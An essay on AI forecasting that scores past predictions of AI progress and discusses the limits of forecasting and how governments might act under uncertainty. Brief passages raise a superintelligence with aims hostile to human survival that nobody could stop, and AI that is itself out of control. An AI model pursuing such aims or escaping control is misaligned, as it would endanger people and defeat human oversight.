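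*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, the time needed to train a successor system. If that time fell from months to weeks and kept falling, a very fast intelligence explosion would become more plausible. If it stayed at several months, forecasts of superintelligence within weeks of the first automated researcher would be hard to defend, though superintelligence within a few years would remain possible.

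Tests of how broadly AI improves should use tasks from fields where AI companies have collected little data and a computer can't check the answers. Specialists could choose the tasks in advance and judge the results without knowing whether a person or an AI produced them. If faster AI research soon brought large gains in these fields too, there would be much less reason for Tadepalli's doubt. If AI kept making discoveries in mathematics and software but hardly improved at running a hotel or advising a patient, the self-improvement loop would be real but limited to certain fields.

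## Scoring the forecasts that have come due

Nobody can yet score a forecast of superintelligence, but many forecasts of smaller steps have come due. The best-known old predictions of human-level AI gave dates that were too early. Since 2022, forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

### "Twenty years away"

Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for AI of roughly human ability. Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, or the year by which the predictor thought such AI had a 50% chance of arriving, if that was stated.

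The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, but 34 of the 95 predictions clustered at 16 to 25 years after they were written. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 had clustered in much the same way.

One cynical explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but too far off for anyone to check during the predictor's career. Another is the *Maes–Garreau law*, named after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau, which says that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. The data give this law little support. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of its end. If the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years on either side, about 17% would have fallen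 in that range.

The paper's most striking finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this came from a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The data had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" or on something else, such as a model. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

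| Predictors | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

These percentages are based on small numbers, but the groups now look different. People who work on AGI expect it much sooner than other AI researchers do. The table can't show which group is more accurate, because nobody had built human-level AI by then.

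The failed predictions prove less than they seem to, because until human-level AI exists, the only predictions of it that can come due are those that were too early. Someone who said in 2010 that AI was 16 to 25 years away was predicting 2026 to 2035, and could still be right. Published predictions may also be unrepresentative. In a 1970s survey, which the database seems to count as a single prediction, most computer scientists apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* rejects the common view that past forecasts were unreasonably optimistic, though it makes an exception for a handful of very early ones.

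People have predicted "about twenty years" in many different decades, so a forecast of that length is weak evidence. Some prominent medians are still in that range, including 24 years for high-level machine intelligence in the 2023 survey of AI researchers and 24 years for AGI among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts in 2026. The similarity to older forecasts may be a coincidence, but a reader should ask what evidence led to the date and whether the forecaster would have given a similar wait ten years earlier.

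Armstrong and Sotala's better argument rests on research on expertise, not on the database. That research shows that experts judge well when they soon find out whether they were right, which people who predicted human-level AI never did. Forecasters who predict next year's AI test scores get this feedback soon enough to learn from it.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In its 2022 persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute put 172 questions to 169 superforecasters and specialists. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions whose answers are now known. Four of the AI results surprised both groups. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

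| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad question is a simple example of Brier scoring. AI reached the gold standard, so the outcome counts as 1. The superforecasters score (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the specialists score (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, so both groups did badly.

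If AI had failed, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the specialists 0.0074. The specialists' higher probability therefore improved their score by 0.12 relative to the superforecasters', and would have worsened it by only 0.007 if AI had failed. But a single miss can't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated. Someone who gives a 2.3% chance to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one to happen. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence of bad calibration, though these four are closely related.

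Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. The specialists' advantage on AI disappeared in the overall results partly because the tournament also covered climate technology, where progress was slower than either group expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and specialists $3.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air was 32 times too high, and the specialists' was 60 times too high.

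The specialists expected faster progress in both fields but were closer to the truth only in AI. They may have understood AI better, or they may tend to be optimistic about technology in general and happened to be right about AI. Four AI questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

The institute also compared people's forecasts with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual superforecasters and specialists failed to beat either rule. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was still no sign that it beat the trend rule. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit simple rules. Even so, anyone who wants credit for a forecast should be able to show that it was more accurate than extending the existing trend.

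### Benchmarks, time horizons and revenue

Later surveys focused on AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts that 421 people gave in a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, around the start of 2025. Many of them were early in their AI careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. In October 2026, Todd reviewed the previous eighteen months, including his own forecasts for LEAP, the institute's expert panel.

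| Measure | Who forecast | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding), end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest median | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
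| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (coding), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were too low, though higher than most people's. He did better on the time horizon, which he predicted would reach 6 hours by the end of 2026. As of October, that forecast seemed on course to be right.

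The AI Digest's forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, partly because some of them answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* explains that the median pre-announcement forecast for the end of 2025 was already too low by the end of 2024. Later respondents gave much higher numbers, so a crowd's accuracy on a fast-moving test can depend on when its members answer.

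Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. At the low end of a test, the same amount of progress that takes a score from 2% to 4% takes a score of 10% to about 20%, not 12%, so anyone who thinks in percentage points will expect too little.

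Revenue is the clearest miss in the AI Digest survey. Respondents were more excited about AI than nearly anyone else, but they predicted only about half of the actual revenue. This was partly because the organisers gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, while revenue actually grew almost fivefold.

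Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts underestimated it by less, and that those who overestimated it were mainly the heads of AI companies.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

The largest miss in Todd's review is the December 2024 survey's median forecast of about 2054 for solving a famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's internal Claude models solved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

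The apparent error of 28 years may depend on how the question was worded. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues asked when it would be *feasible* for an AI to receive a list of long-standing problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and "solve one without more input from humans". Feasible meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. The 2024 survey is from the same series and probably used much the same wording.

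The ban on human input makes the question stricter than the headline suggests. By his own account, Alpöge guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end, so a strict judge might not accept the Riemann proof. The definition of "feasible" makes the question easier, since a laboratory only has to be able to build such a system. Any problem on the list will do, so the judge would also have other cases to consider. Todd dates AI's first solution of a Millennium Prize problem to September, when OpenAI published its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists two Navier–Stokes problems and the Riemann hypothesis among those solved with substantial help from AI.

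The median forecast of 2054 is very hard to defend, although it is debatable whether AI met the strict test in 2026 or will meet it in 2027.

LEAP's experts answered an easier question in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports a median probability of 60% that AI would solve, *or substantially assist* in solving, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter gave only 30%. The Riemann proof clearly counts, so the three forecasts have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.04 and 0.49, respectively.

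The score of 0.16 makes the panel's forecast look better than it was, because it doesn't account for the event coming about fourteen years before the deadline. If the yearly chance is constant, 60% over fifteen years works out to only about 6% a year. Anyone who had used the median this way to plan for 2026 would have been almost as surprised as the survey respondents. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, which he calls "woefully off". He had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

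A few people did much better. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with a correct forecast in July 2025, which Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy". *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes an earlier forecast by the AI researcher Christian Szegedy. In 2020, he pointed out that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they should overtake them at proving theorems by 2030. His listeners took this for a joke because he was extrapolating from only two points, but his date now looks cautious.

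That doesn't make it a good method. When enough people extend enough trends, someone will be right, and people will remember that forecast. Szegedy may well have had better reasons than the two points, but we can't tell from scoring one forecast whether it came from insight or luck.

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. They distinguished "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, from "insight", which needs an unexpected idea. They thought people were quite good at predicting grind and poor at predicting insight. The date of the proof turned out to depend heavily on how quickly AI improved. That improvement was closer to grind, because companies achieved it with a great deal of money and computing power, and much of it was visible in test scores beforehand.

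### Company leaders and *AI 2027*

Todd's rule for the heads of AI companies is that whatever they expect within six months will take six to eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, makes public predictions about AI look much worse. By September, it had settled five, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The four misses were:

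- that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 (the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton)
- that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 (Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic)
- that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Musk)
- that AI agents would "join the workforce" in 2025 (Altman).

Todd's rule and the website's count are compatible, because the site collects the most publicized predictions, which are probably bolder than average, and gives no credit for being nearly right. It counts Amodei's forecast and Hinton's each as a miss, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, while hospitals still employ radiologists five years after Hinton's date. A planner would want to know that Amodei's forecast was much closer. Someone deciding whether to believe an executive's exact date can learn more from the site's strict count, although five predictions are too few for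 a useful percentage.

The scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025 contains enough numbers to check in more detail. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each number with what happened and calculated how fast events were moving relative to the scenario. A pace of 100% means events are on schedule, and 50% means they take twice as long. In February, they put the overall pace at about 65%. They raised this to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%.

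The scenario has coding fully automated at the start of 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year, about 21 and 33 months after publication. If progress runs at 90% of the scenario's pace, those dates move to around March 2027 and spring 2028. At 70%, they move to around October 2027 and early 2029. That is a small error so far for such a detailed and aggressive scenario. It even underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of about $65 billion.

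The forecasters graded their own work, and these figures depend on how they averaged. In February, averaging over categories of prediction gave 58–66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75–84%. To their credit, they chose the method that gave the lower score. The most important steps also haven't come due. In the scenario, progress speeds up sharply once AI automates coding, and a good match in the slower early months is only weak evidence about whether that will happen.

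### Where little changed

Forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by now were right. Todd was among them, writing in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on mostly as normal for a while. He reports no large effect on GDP or jobs by October 2026. People were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, which is more than the 4% most forecasters had expected but still a small share.

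Public opinion also moved less than AI enthusiasts expected. The AI Digest's median forecaster predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The actual figure was about 0.6%.

Forecasting no change in GDP took less skill than forecasting FrontierMath, because large economies rarely change course within two years. It was still a useful forecast, and anyone who inferred mass unemployment from the benchmark scores would have been badly wrong. The errors of the last few years were mostly about what AI can do and how much companies can sell. People who expected society to change slowly haven't been proven wrong yet, but the results so far would look the same whether AI's larger effects are five or fifty years away.

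### How much a good score is worth

A forecaster's record provides less evidence than the number of questions suggests when the results are correlated. The same new model can raise scores in mathematics, coding and computer use within a week, so someone who underestimates it will miss on all three. Epoch AI notes that results on the AI Digest's benchmarks are strongly correlated. If the errors on four questions have a correlation of 0.8, the four provide about as much evidence about a forecaster's typical error as 1.2 unrelated questions.

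Whoever does the scoring also chooses the questions and the period. In March 2025, Todd published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and his review covers eighteen months in which AI progress sped up. Any scoring of such a period will favour people who expected fast progress, including those who always expect it. He is open about his own misses, and the institute's figures support his general conclusion. That conclusion is probably right, though the exact ranking of the groups is less certain.

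A more basic problem is that people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about AGI. In the AI Digest survey, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later. Erdil, for instance, expects AGI to take decades, partly because he thinks high benchmark scores are weak evidence of how close it is. A score of 100% on FrontierMath won't change his mind, and shouldn't, unless the score also starts to predict what AI can do in ordinary jobs.

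The Forecasting Research Institute found only near-zero correlations between accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and views about threats to humanity by 2100. The forecasters who were most accurate about the next three years therefore don't share a view of these threats that others could adopt.

Errors in experts' short forecasts give a forecaster good reason to raise next year's benchmark forecasts, but much less reason to move the median forecast for AGI by any particular number of years. Suppose recent events had typically arrived in half the time experts expected. Halving the wait for AGI as well would bring the median forward from 2050 to 2038. But the recent errors came from misjudging how quickly test scores and sales would rise. The long wait for AGI may come from doubts about robots, data or the difficulty of learning on the job, which the short forecasts did not test.

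The tournament's next batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%. If he doesn't, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, a difference too small to show which group forecasts better. Their scores will be 0.98 and 0.83 if he does, which would be very poor for both groups.

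## What no forecasting method can remove, and how to decide anyway

Better data would settle some disputes about AI forecasts. AI companies could publish the figures they now keep secret, and a few more years of scored predictions would show more clearly who forecasts AI well over short periods. In early 2025, after astronomers had given the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, further measurements resolved the question. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) quotes at length the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who contrast the asteroid with nuclear war. The risk of nuclear war depends largely on how events unfold, so further observations probably wouldn't settle it.

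Forecasts of transformative AI involve both kinds of uncertainty, and four problems would remain even if every company opened its records.

### No past cases

Nobody can show that their AGI forecasts are well calibrated, because that would take many known outcomes and AGI hasn't arrived. Its arrival would supply only one outcome, and it would come too late for the forecast to be useful.

Forecasters can point to their records on other subjects, but Sarma and colleagues warn that people who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may be badly calibrated on long, vague ones. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's record on elections is not a good reason to believe the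 prediction about aliens.

The blogger Scott Alexander defends probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). Any particular impeachment or election happens only once, but a skilled team can still be well calibrated across many such questions, and an oil trader who used the team's numbers would do better in the long run than one who guessed.

Alexander is right that a unique event can still be forecast. But forecasters' track records mostly cover questions about familiar institutions over months or a few years. The nearest equivalent for AGI is a track record on AI milestones, and forecasters with equally good records on those disagree by decades about AGI. This problem can ease gradually as forecasts of milestones closer to AGI, such as AI replacing the programmers at an AI company, are tested, but forecasters will still have to extrapolate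 from those milestones to AGI itself.

### Discoveries nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict history scientifically. *Historical Laws*, a 1959 notice of the book, sums up the main argument: the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict that growth by rational or scientific methods. Popper thought the second claim convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the example that someone in 1957 with a clear idea of the internet and how it would work would already have made much of the discovery.

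People can predict that a discovery will come without knowing what it will be. When Christian Szegedy predicted in 2020 that computers would overtake people at proving theorems by 2030, he didn't need to know what the proofs would be. Chip engineers likewise predicted how many transistors would fit on a chip before they knew how to make them that small. So the journalist Samuel Brittan went too far when he wrote, in a review Routledge prints on its page for the book, that it "puts paid to all attempts at futurology".

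Popper's point limits how precisely anyone can date a discovery. If AGI needs only more computing power and better training data, forecasters can estimate when companies will have them. If it needs a new idea, forecasters can't examine that idea to see how hard it is to find, so they can only allow for the possibility. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that no new idea is needed, and puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 80% if none is needed and 15% if one is. The overall chance is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 15%, or 41%. The 40% is a guess about whether AGI needs an undiscovered idea, and another forecaster could reasonably say 10%, which would lower the total to 21.5%.

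Popper also objected to people who claim to have found a law of historical development. Scientists test a law on new cases, but human history is a single case. In a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, he compares this to watching just one caterpillar. An observer could never predict from that alone that it will become a butterfly.

This objection applies directly to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which wasn't the first law of its kind. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and in 1904 proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general. He later extended it to thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

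In *The same old historicism, now on AI*, Perone objects to people claiming scientific status for such predictions, but not to their making them. One commenter on the post, who had worked at the research firm Gartner, reported that audits found their team's predictions about information security right about 82% of the time. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how difficult the questions were. But Perone's distinction is useful, because a forecaster can extend a trend and attach a probability to it without calling it a law.

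### Life after superintelligence

Vinge's argument for a prediction horizon is that people can't work out what a much more intelligent mind will do, because anyone who could would be as intelligent as that mind. He was still confident that such minds would come. According to Fisher and Severini, he wrote in 1983 that the process leading to the singularity "cannot yet be predicted", but that this didn't matter.

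Anyone who fully accepts Vinge's claim has to give up predicting either utopia or ruin, since both lie beyond the horizon. In 2021 Altman expected technology to produce an "unimaginably great" future. If nobody can imagine that future, it is hard to see how he knows it will be great. The same problem applies to people who say that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible and would certainly kill everyone.

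Complete ignorance also doesn't make utopia and ruin equally likely. Someone who lists only those two outcomes might give each 50%. Adding "much like today" to the list would reduce each to a third, although the person has learned nothing.

A weaker version of Vinge's claim allows forecasters to predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. A beginner who plays chess against the world champion can't predict the champion's moves but can predict who will win, because the beginner knows what the champion wants and what the rules allow. To predict ruin in the same way, a forecaster has to assume that a superintelligence would have aims that conflict with human survival and that nobody could stop it. Predicting utopia requires assuming that its aims would suit people, or that people would stay in control and use it well. Researchers can collect some evidence on these assumptions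 before superintelligence exists, for example by testing whether current AI pursues aims its developers didn't intend, but they can't be sure that the results will carry over to a far more capable system.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. They concluded that futures like these can't be proved or disproved and that readers can only judge how plausible they are. They recommend paying less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to the conditions that would have to hold for it to happen, which is also good advice for people who predict utopia.

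Narayanan and Kapoor place the limit of useful prediction nearer than Vinge does. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, they write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. They therefore don't try to predict what comes after a world in which AI is much more advanced but still an ordinary technology. The AI Futures Project replies that a problem can be worth preparing for decades ahead, and gives the example of antibiotics, which people now wish doctors had prescribed more sparingly long ago. That example supports preparing for dangers whose cause people can already identify, so it helps less if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can yet see what comes next.

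### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can affect its own outcome, because it can change how much money companies spend on AI. The best-known precedent is Moore's law, which began as an observation about past progress in computer chips. The American semiconductor industry then used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies, investors and governments planned their research around it. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knew that a company that didn't keep pace would fall behind. Its success also depended on companies paying for far more research each decade and on smaller transistors being physically possible.

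Sarma and colleagues think AI forecasts can work in a similar way. Optimistic ones attract money and talent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make governments complacent. Fisher and Severini add that people who think AGI is inevitable have a strong reason to build it first. They argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Moore's law gave chip engineers a specific target for each new generation, but "AGI by 2030" doesn't specify what to build, so it probably affects budgets more than designs. A frightening forecast can also turn out wrong because it leads governments to slow AI down.

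In principle, forecasters can allow for their own influence. Suppose AGI would have a 20% chance of arriving by 2035 if nobody published a forecast, and every 10 points in the published forecast add 5 points to the true chance by attracting investment. If the forecast is *p*, the true chance is

20% + 0.5 × *p*

Publishing 20% would raise the true chance to 30%, so the forecast would be too low. A forecast of 40% would be correct, because the true chance would then also be 40%. If the forecast instead causes alarm, so that publishing *p* makes the true chance 60% − 0.5 × *p*, the correct forecast is again 40%.

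A forecast can therefore be accurate even if it affects the outcome, but the forecaster has to know how strong the effect is. The effect is close to zero for most forecasters. It could be large if company heads and governments all believe the forecast, but nobody knows how large. Data on how investment responds to forecasts would help estimate it, though people may react differently next time.

The effect also makes forecasts harder to score. If a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, the warning looks wrong afterwards unless the forecaster said what would happen without new precautions.

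### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They think there are only three ways to justify such an estimate to a skeptic, and that all three fail.

One forecasting method is to count past cases. Car insurers can do this because they have records of similar drivers, though their estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which records they use. There is no comparable record for human extinction caused by AI.

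Another method is to calculate the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests also help to show how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has such a theory for AI. Researchers can use the human brain to estimate how much computing power AGI needs, but not whether people would lose control of it.

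That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%. A quarter of them said 0.25% or less, and another quarter said 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record wouldn't show whom to believe, because scoring hardly penalises people who exaggerate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one never says less than 1%. They calculate that with Brier scores, it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher in accuracy.

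The number is so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough. If all the questions were about events with a true chance below 1%, about 800 would be enough. A determined organiser could collect that many, so exaggeration of small risks can sometimes be detected. But someone who judges the risk of floods and coups well might still be wrong about AI.

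Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful. But they object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of numbers that reasonable people can reject. One example they give is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would hurt companies and users who benefit from open models.

The AI Futures Project replies that nuclear war has the same problem. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed tenfold. Governments prepare for nuclear war despite this disagreement. The AI Futures Project also recalls early March 2020, when some people thought a COVID-19 pandemic was too speculative to worry about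 because it required assumptions that nobody had yet proved. It accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of treating deep uncertainty as evidence of safety.

The COVID-19 example is memorable partly because the people who worried turned out to be right. The group acknowledges that other scares came to nothing, such as the 1910 scare about Halley's Comet. The accusation is also a little unfair, since Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to act. A reader commenting on their essay pointed out a more serious weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably *increase* the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know whether a restriction would raise or lower it.

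Alexander points out that people who avoid numbers have to use words such as "unlikely", which can hide the difference between 5% and 25%. He also argues that a probability doesn't need to show how much someone knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction. That is true, but a gambler would treat the two coins differently, because a few test flips before betting could reveal a bias in the second coin and would reveal nothing about the first. A government has the same reason to ask what evidence lies behind a number and how easily new evidence could change it.

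Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no government should put 3% into a cost-benefit calculation as if someone had measured it. They also claim that those who want restrictions must justify their numbers while opponents needn't. That is a principle about liberty, which people can accept or reject whatever they think of forecasting.

### Different errors to avoid

People who agree on the evidence can also disagree about what to believe because they fear different mistakes. Fisher and Severini divide prominent writers on AI into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will do so. They divide each camp further by tolerance for epistemic risk, the risk of believing something false. The last column of the table gives the mistake each position is most exposed to.

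| Position | Example | View | Likely mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong transformationalist | Kurzweil | The change is inevitable | Announcing a change that never comes |
| Weak transformationalist | Bostrom | The change is likely if trends continue and superintelligence is possible | Giving it too high a probability |
| Weak skeptic | Modis | Growth will level off | Predicting the wrong ceiling |
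| Strong skeptic | The economist Daron Acemoglu | Forecasts beyond about ten years aren't worth making | Missing a change that starts later |

Modis has made the mistake listed in his row. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected use to level off at about 72%, but by the time of the study about 92% of Americans were online.

The evidence rarely forces anyone to change position. Acemoglu argued in 2024 that AI trained on human behaviour won't outperform humans where there is no good information about the right outcome. This year's AI-generated mathematical proofs don't refute him, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. A transformationalist can see the same proofs as further evidence that AI capabilities are steadily improving.

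People who agree on the probability of transformative AI can still make opposite choices if they weigh errors differently. Suppose one person thinks that missing a real change would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm. That person should start preparing once the probability exceeds 5%. Someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should wait until it exceeds 50%. If both give transformative AI a 10% chance, the first prepares and the second doesn't. Better forecasting would lead them to the same choice only if it moved their estimate below 5% or above 50%.

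Fisher and Severini's study interprets what well-known people have written. It doesn't measure anyone's tolerance for error, so it can't show how much of the disagreement comes from differences in that tolerance. They think strong transformationalists have the most to prove, since they have to be certain that non-biological intelligence is possible, that long-run historical patterns will hold and that growth will stay exponential. That is fair, but few of the forecasts in dispute in late 2026 claim certainty, and a forecaster who gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance can be much less sure of those three claims.

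### Acting without an agreed date

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments treat forecasts of AGI the way defence planners treat a war over Taiwan. The planners pick scenarios that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for, and work out a response to each without waiting for everyone to agree on a probability. Some measures make sense in nearly all the scenarios, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems. Others make sense only if AGI is close, or only if it is far away, and governments should say openly which assumption they are making.

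Planners can choose in advance what would trigger a review of those assumptions. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers: AI completing several-week software projects without help, and AI automating more than half of AI research. The first may be near, because METR put the longest time horizon at about a working week in its November 2026 tests.

They advise against making any response automatic, because it is hard to know in advance what a milestone will mean. AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. That record also shows that triggers are weak when they lead only to a discussion. A government could commit to publishing a decision, with reasons, within a month of a trigger, while leaving open what it will decide.

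They also recommend *conditional* forecasts. A minister who knows only that a disaster has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether a proposed law would lower that to 10% or raise it to 30%. Forecasters can answer this by estimating the probability with and without the law. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrated why this matters with asteroids. If people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection programme. The forecast "without action" is harder to define for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development.

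Preparation has drawbacks too. Money spent on a distant danger isn't available for present ones, and early regulation can favour large companies or discourage useful research, in which case nobody will know what that research would have found. If the shortest timelines are right, many preparations won't be ready in time, so Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with those that governments can finish quickly.

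Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that build *resilience*, the capacity to deal with harm when it comes. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists measures that would help whatever AI turns out to be, including early warning systems, whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting. The AI Futures Project expects AI to advance far faster than they do, yet it supports several of the same measures. Agreement between people with such different timelines is good evidence that the case for these measures doesn't depend on when transformative AI arrives.

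Other policies can reduce one risk while increasing another. Narayanan and Kapoor favour releasing AI models openly because this spreads power and gives defenders good tools, but they accept that it might make a superintelligence harder to control. Limiting who can have powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence, but it concentrates the market and leaves everyone exposed if the few companies in charge make a mistake.

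Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argue that such limits would gain only a few months, since open models are only months behind the best closed ones. They write that society coped with earlier cyberattacks through better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. They admit that governments have done little to build resilience to AI, which needs new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, while a ban needs only one decision by the executive. Their historical cases involve people misusing tools. Resilience may be much less useful against AI that is itself out of control because, as the AI Futures Project points out, the defenders' AI might have the same fault as the attackers'.

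### When a disputed probability changes the choice

When policies conflict, a decision-maker needs some estimate of probability, but a rough one may be enough. Suppose a government is considering three responses to a possible AI disaster. The costs in the next table are invented. The last four columns give the expected cost of each response at different probabilities that the danger is real.

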